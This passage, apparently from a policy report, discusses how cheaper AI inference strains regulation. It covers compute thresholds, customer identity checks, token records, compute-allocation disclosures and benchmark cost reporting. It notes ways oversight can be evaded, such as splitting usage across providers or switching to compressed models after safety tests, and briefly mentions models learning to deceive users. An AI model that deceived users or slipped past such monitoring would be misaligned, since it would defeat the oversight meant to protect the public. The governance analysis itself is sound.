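More efficient serving would rarely change which companies this rule covers. The sample definition counts activities intended to develop or train advanced models, so the cost of serving customers probably falls outside it. More efficient inference could even lower a company's counted spending, because the same amount of reinforcement learning would cost less. But once the rule covers a company, its duties can extend to all the company's models, including a small one that becomes important only because it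 is cheap to run.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models do. They also describe risks that can't be identified from any single model's training compute. A company might run hundreds of small models together, or combine a capable agent with a weaker model that knows more about biological weapons. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky.

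Under their approach, a company could report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models, and what tests it had used. It might also have to report any major decision likely to raise capabilities substantially. Nobody would need to decide whether a cheaper version counted as a new model. But the reports would reliably cover gains in serving efficiency only if the law required them to include the cost of a task or the size of the test budgets.

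One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious.

They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier. If that happens, they think rules for the leading companies would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the other companies. Cheaper inference makes this problem worse. A company that hosts other developers' open-weight models could serve an enormous number of tokens while spending almost nothing on research.

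They are also wary of rules on particular uses of AI, which can burden far more people. A Texas bill considered in 2025, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, it might have applied to an employer who just advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. Such rules also come too late for risks that arise in training, such as a model learning to deceive its users.

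Which companies to cover isn't settled even where laws exist. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists this among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53. The federal executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers, according to Lawfare. Such a body might be able to change a test budget or a retest factor without waiting for Congress. Critics worry that the industry would capture it or that it would stifle development, but the Lawfare article argues that careful design could limit both risks.

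### Customer checks and usage records

Companies that rent out chips or sell access to models could check who their customers are and record what those customers use. As Ansari explains, the researchers Egan and Heim proposed identity checks, similar to those banks make, for cloud customers who develop advanced AI. Heim and others also proposed that cloud companies keep records, verify claims and help enforce rules.

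Identity checks are harder to apply to inference than to training. Large training runs come from a few identifiable customers who rent many chips for a long time, while inference consists of a huge number of small requests, many sent by software. Checking every account could be expensive and slow, but checking only large accounts would encourage customers to split their use among several providers.

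A company's records depend on what it sells. If a customer rents 1,000 chips and installs serving software that triples their output, the cloud company still records 1,000 chips and sends the same bill. A company that sells access to a model records tokens, so it would see if a customer started using three times as many, but not how much chip time each token took.

Ansari found that the main providers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, already offer records that count cached and reasoning tokens separately from other tokens. A regulator could use these records to see whether customers were responding to lower prices by letting models reason for longer. But no provider in the survey reported the energy used for each request, which would be better evidence of serving efficiency.

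Privacy is the strongest objection. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it's unclear how much of it privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR would allow. A monthly token total for each customer would reveal much less about people, but it wouldn't show whether a customer was running a fraud campaign or a translation business. The text of the requests may also no longer exist when investigators look for it. OpenAI, for example, keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers opt out of data retention.

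### Fifteen mechanisms out of twenty

Ansari's September 2026 survey covers twenty mechanisms for governing inference, including token records and identity checks. Six monitor what a model or customer is doing, seven help verify claims, and seven limit what people or models can do. Ansari found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use, including rate limits, output filters and the power to suspend an account.

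The count overstates how ready regulation is. A mechanism gets the top rating when at least one major provider uses the underlying technology, even if no regulator receives the information or can check it. Token accounting qualifies because providers need it for billing. Reports of safety tests also qualify, although outsiders have to trust the developer to report honestly. The ratings assume a largely cooperative provider, and Ansari considers the mechanisms much weaker against a well-resourced operator who wants to evade them.

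The ratings also depend partly on judgement. A second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five, and rated the other two one step more cautiously.

Some of the five remaining mechanisms would be especially useful here. A secure record of which model produced an answer could show that a provider had switched to a compressed version after the safety tests. Ansari expects one approach, running the model in a protected part of the chip, to take two or three years. Mathematical proofs of each answer are further off, because they take far too much computation to be commercially practical for the largest models.

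### Showing where the compute goes

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish how they divide their compute among purposes, so that outsiders can check whether a company is putting less of it into making models more capable. The basic accounting has four steps.

1. The company logs the chip-hours each job uses, with details such as the user and the type of chip. For inference, it also logs the model, the number of tokens and whether the output will feed into training.
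2. It converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-hours, and separates work that makes models more capable from other work. It also estimates how much of its capacity is idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an explanation of the method and likely errors.
4. An outside auditor checks them.

In one example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for research that makes models more capable and 19 per cent to serve customers. Another 2 per cent serves customers whose conversations the company also uses for training. Safety filters and other research each take 4 per cent, and 7 per cent is idle.

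Suppose serving becomes three times as efficient and customers want the same amount of output. The share of capacity used to serve them falls from 21 to 7 per cent. If the company gives all the freed capacity to capabilities research, the research share rises from 64 to 78 per cent, and the change appears in the next disclosure. But if customers respond by buying three times as many tokens, the disclosed shares stay the same.

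An auditor could find the difference in the company's own log, which contains both tokens and chip-hours. Dividing tokens by chip-hours gives each model's output per chip-hour. The auditor could publish that figure beside the shares, along with the speed each user received, since slower service lets every chip produce more tokens. Companies would probably resist, because competitors could use the figure to estimate their costs.

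The accounting requires a lot of logging and an auditor with access to sensitive records. The hardest part is classifying the work, since one experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen acknowledge they can't define capabilities work precisely. They would count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and would have the company describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it didn't count.

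Scher and Thiergart describe similar accounting for international agreements. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, inspectors check it, and the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a banned training run. If inference becomes three times as efficient, the same unexplained hours can produce three times as much synthetic training data. An agreement that also limited such data would need to allow for such efficiency gains.

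### Publishing the cost of a score

The easiest proposal to carry out comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who want evaluators to publish the price of running a benchmark along with the score. Without the price, they argue, readers can't easily tell whether a better score reflects a technical improvement or more spending. They had to recover many of the token prices for their own study from archived web pages because nobody had kept a complete public record.

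Published token counts would let outsiders check whether a model had become five times cheaper to run, if a rule required new safety tests at that point. For example, a test that uses 50 million tokens at $10 per million costs $500. If the price later falls to $2 per million, anyone with the token count can work out that the same test would now cost $100, without repeating it. The evaluator should list input, output and cached tokens separately, because their prices differ and may not fall together.

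The objection is that the cost of running an ordinary benchmark is a poor measure of danger. If the price of answering mathematics questions falls fivefold, a regulator still doesn't know whether the model can now complete a cyberattack. Public prices also leave out the developer's internal costs, and the cheapest host of an open-weight model may be running a compressed version that would score differently.

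### Models that people run in private

Most of these proposals depend on a company that can test the model, count its tokens or check its customers. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own chips, there may be no such company. They can install a faster serving engine or run the model for longer without telling anyone. Ansari points out that such private use leaves no shared system to monitor, so the remaining option is to regulate the chips.

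Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion. To monitor a model fully, inspectors would have to know about every copy in use. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre, and monitoring that data centre closely. This can't work once the developer has published the weights.

Large private services still need many chips, which regulators may be able to find. For smaller users, the best time to apply rules is before release, when the developer can test the model with the budgets those users are likely to have later. If better software and chips together cut costs by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4 a year, $1,000 will buy about 6 to 14 times as many tokens in three years. To test what a user could do then with $1,000 a task, a developer would have to budget about $6,000 to $14,000 a task at today's prices. The results would apply only to the weights as released, and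 anyone who downloads them can train the model further.
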